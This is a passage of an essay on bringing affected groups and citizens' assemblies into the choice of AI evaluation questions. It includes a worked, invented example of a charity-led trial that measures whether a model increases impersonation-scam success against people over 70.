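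Affected groups also know about harms that experts overlook. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of an Indian woman who asks a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to prison. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the law. A lawyer might mark this as correct, but a helpline counsellor would see that it ignores her question and might put her off seeking help. The organisation's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* also points out that most benchmarks miss how models cope with therapy conversations lasting several hours.

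*How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, treats lived experience as something that can improve the science, because an AI system's effects depend on the social setting in which people use it. But people can be wrong about what caused a harm, and a vivid story does not show how common the harm is. Evaluators can use people's accounts to decide what to investigate and then check how often it happens.

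The third reason is that technical knowledge alone cannot settle a research agenda. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that there are endless truths to discover, and that people's values partly determine which ones deserve attention. He calls science "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions people would choose together after learning what research could achieve and what others need. He distinguishes this from "vulgar democracy", in which people vote for whatever they already prefer.

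Kitcher's standard describes an imaginary discussion, so it gives no guidance on whom to invite to a real one. A developer could claim that well-informed people would choose its existing list of evaluation questions. The developer may be right, but the only way to find out is to inform some people and ask them.

The values involved can be quite specific. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) points out that several images of a community's artefacts may all be accurate, but its members can still have good reason to prefer one as a picture of themselves. Deciding what is measurable involves similar choices. In the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalls that New York City required audits of hiring software for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but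 not disability. When campaigners asked why, they heard that disability would be too hard to measure. A disabled job applicant might reasonably have preferred an imperfect test to none. Givens suggests that affected groups should have advisory councils.

### Organised interests and rare disasters

Organised groups could capture the process. A charity with a press office can send hundreds of supporters to an open survey, while people who are ashamed of having been cheated may not answer. Funding could also give companies influence over the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Google's philanthropic arm among its funders, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. Nothing indicates that these ties have distorted its questions, but the James Lind Alliance's partnerships refuse company money to avoid suspicion of such influence.

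People can suggest harms to test for without seeing hazardous information, since developers already publish the names of the harms they test for. A panel deciding what result is acceptable would need more detail, but mainly about consequences. For example, it could consider whether a rise from 10% to 30% in novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task is tolerable without seeing the protocol. A few vetted members could check that the summary given to the panel was fair.

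Rare catastrophes are harder to accommodate because participants will not have experienced them. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but a partnership that relied only on participants' experience would rank the pandemic below almost any common fraud. Participants therefore need to hear from specialists before they rank anything, as Kitcher's standard would require. It would also be prudent to reserve some of the testing budget for catastrophic risks, however the public ranks them.

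A related objection is that everyone is exposed to the worst risks, so there is no particular group to invite. This is a good argument against letting victims' organisations decide how to test for pandemics or loss of control, but a weak one for leaving the choice to a company, whose staff are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. Selecting participants at random makes more sense for dangers that everyone shares. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies to be central to international AI governance.

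Landemore's proposal concerns how fast AI should develop, and an assembly would need a much narrower brief to choose evaluation questions. Its members would also depend on experts to tell them how likely each disaster is, and AI developers employ many of those experts. Future people could not attend, but an assembly could ask some members to argue on their behalf. Those members would have to guess what future people want, as would developers and governments.

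### A constructed example: fraud against older people

In this invented example, a charity for older people wants to know whether AI models are making fraud worse. It forms a steering group of people over 70 who have lost money to fraud, their relatives, and police investigators. AI developers can explain what their models do but can't vote, like researchers in Alliance partnerships. Bank staff also advise without voting. They know a lot about how victims come to make payments, but their employers may have to refund the losses and would benefit from a finding that blamed AI.

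The charity runs its survey online, by post and by telephone, and 1,500 people reply. One writes that the message sounded exactly like her grandson. Another asks why his bank let the payment through, and a third no longer answers the phone. An information specialist sorts the replies and sends the question about the bank to the banking regulator, because no test of a model could answer it. About 200 replies concern someone impersonating a relative or friend, and the specialist merges them into one question.

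The partnership checks that existing research has not answered the shortlisted questions, then holds a workshop. Its members put this question first: "Does AI make it easier for a stranger to get my money by pretending to be someone I trust?"

Evaluators can't test that question as it stands because they don't know which model it refers to, who the stranger is, or what would count as easier. Researchers and fraud investigators propose a narrower version: when people with no experience of fraud write text messages posing as a relative, do more recipients aged 70 or over send money if the writers had the model's help?

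The new wording leaves out cloned voices, which would require another company's software. This will disappoint some of the people who replied, so the partnership should approve the wording before anyone builds the test. The basic design follows a suggestion by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. At the workshop described by the National Academies, he proposed that evaluators of AI-written phishing emails could measure how much more efficient AI makes the criminals.

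The baseline is a search engine and ordinary message templates, without generative AI. A developer suggests using a rival's chatbot instead, which would probably make the uplift look smaller. The partnership declines because its members asked what AI as a whole is doing to them, but it agrees to report the rival comparison as a secondary result. The writers use the model with its normal safeguards because the survey was about ordinary criminals.

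The researchers first suggest using the number of recipients who click on a link as the endpoint. The older members object that clicking loses them no money, which is what they fear. So each volunteer gets £50 to look after and agrees to receive a fake scam at some point in the next three months. The endpoint is whether the volunteer sends any of the £50 to the impostor. The researchers explain the deception immediately afterwards, and every volunteer keeps the £50.

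The partnership then sets the threshold. Investigators expect about 4% of recipients to pay when the writers have no AI. If criminals reached a million similar people a year, a rise to 6% would mean 20,000 more victims, and the partnership decides to accept no more than that. The largest acceptable risk ratio is therefore 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. As the FDA did with diabetes drugs, the partnership asks for the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be below the limit.

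A statistician then works out how many volunteers the trial needs. If a fraction *p* of recipients pay in both groups, the number per group that gives a harmless model a 90% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1 − *p*)/*p* × [(1.96 + 1.28) / ln 1.5]²

With *p* at 0.04, this is about 3,070 people per group, or more than 6,100 altogether. The charity can't afford that. If the endpoint were a reply to the message, which perhaps 20% of recipients would send, about 510 people per group would be enough. Both group sizes should be somewhat higher, because messages by the same writer resemble each other.

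The statistician can calculate what each endpoint would cost, and investigators can estimate how often a reply leads to a payment, but neither can say whether a reply is close enough to what the victims care about. The partnership could reluctantly accept replies and keep the limit of 1.5, but this is reasonable only if people who reply to AI-assisted messages are about as likely to pay as people who reply to other messages.

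In the trial, 102 of 510 people reply to messages written without AI and 130 of 510 reply to messages written with it. The risk ratio is 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60). The upper end of the interval is above the limit, so the trial has not shown that the model is acceptable by the standard the partnership set in advance, although the developer points out that the 27% increase is itself well within the limit. Without that standard, the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether the increase is large.

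Specialists have to control some parts of the work. An ethics committee would probably exclude people with dementia who can't give consent, even though they may be among the easiest to deceive. Security staff should publish only the success rates and keep the most successful messages secret, because scammers could use them. Warning volunteers to expect a fake scam will make them more careful than usual, which probably lowers the reply rate in both groups and may change the ratio between their rates.

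The partnership can't make a developer respond to the result. Britain's AI Security Institute already has fraud in its remit, so it could commission the test and ask for access to a model before release. California's and New York's laws would probably not require the developer to act, because they count only harm from a single incident.

Some of what the survey revealed can't be tested before release. No trial can show how many criminals will adopt the model, how much they will improve with practice, or how they will combine it with cloned voices and stolen personal data. A three-month study also can't measure what happens when older people stop answering the phone. The partnership could ask banks and police to track losses after release, and agree in advance what increase should trigger a review. But victims rarely know whether a model wrote the message that fooled them, so investigators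 would struggle to tell how much of any increase was due to AI.
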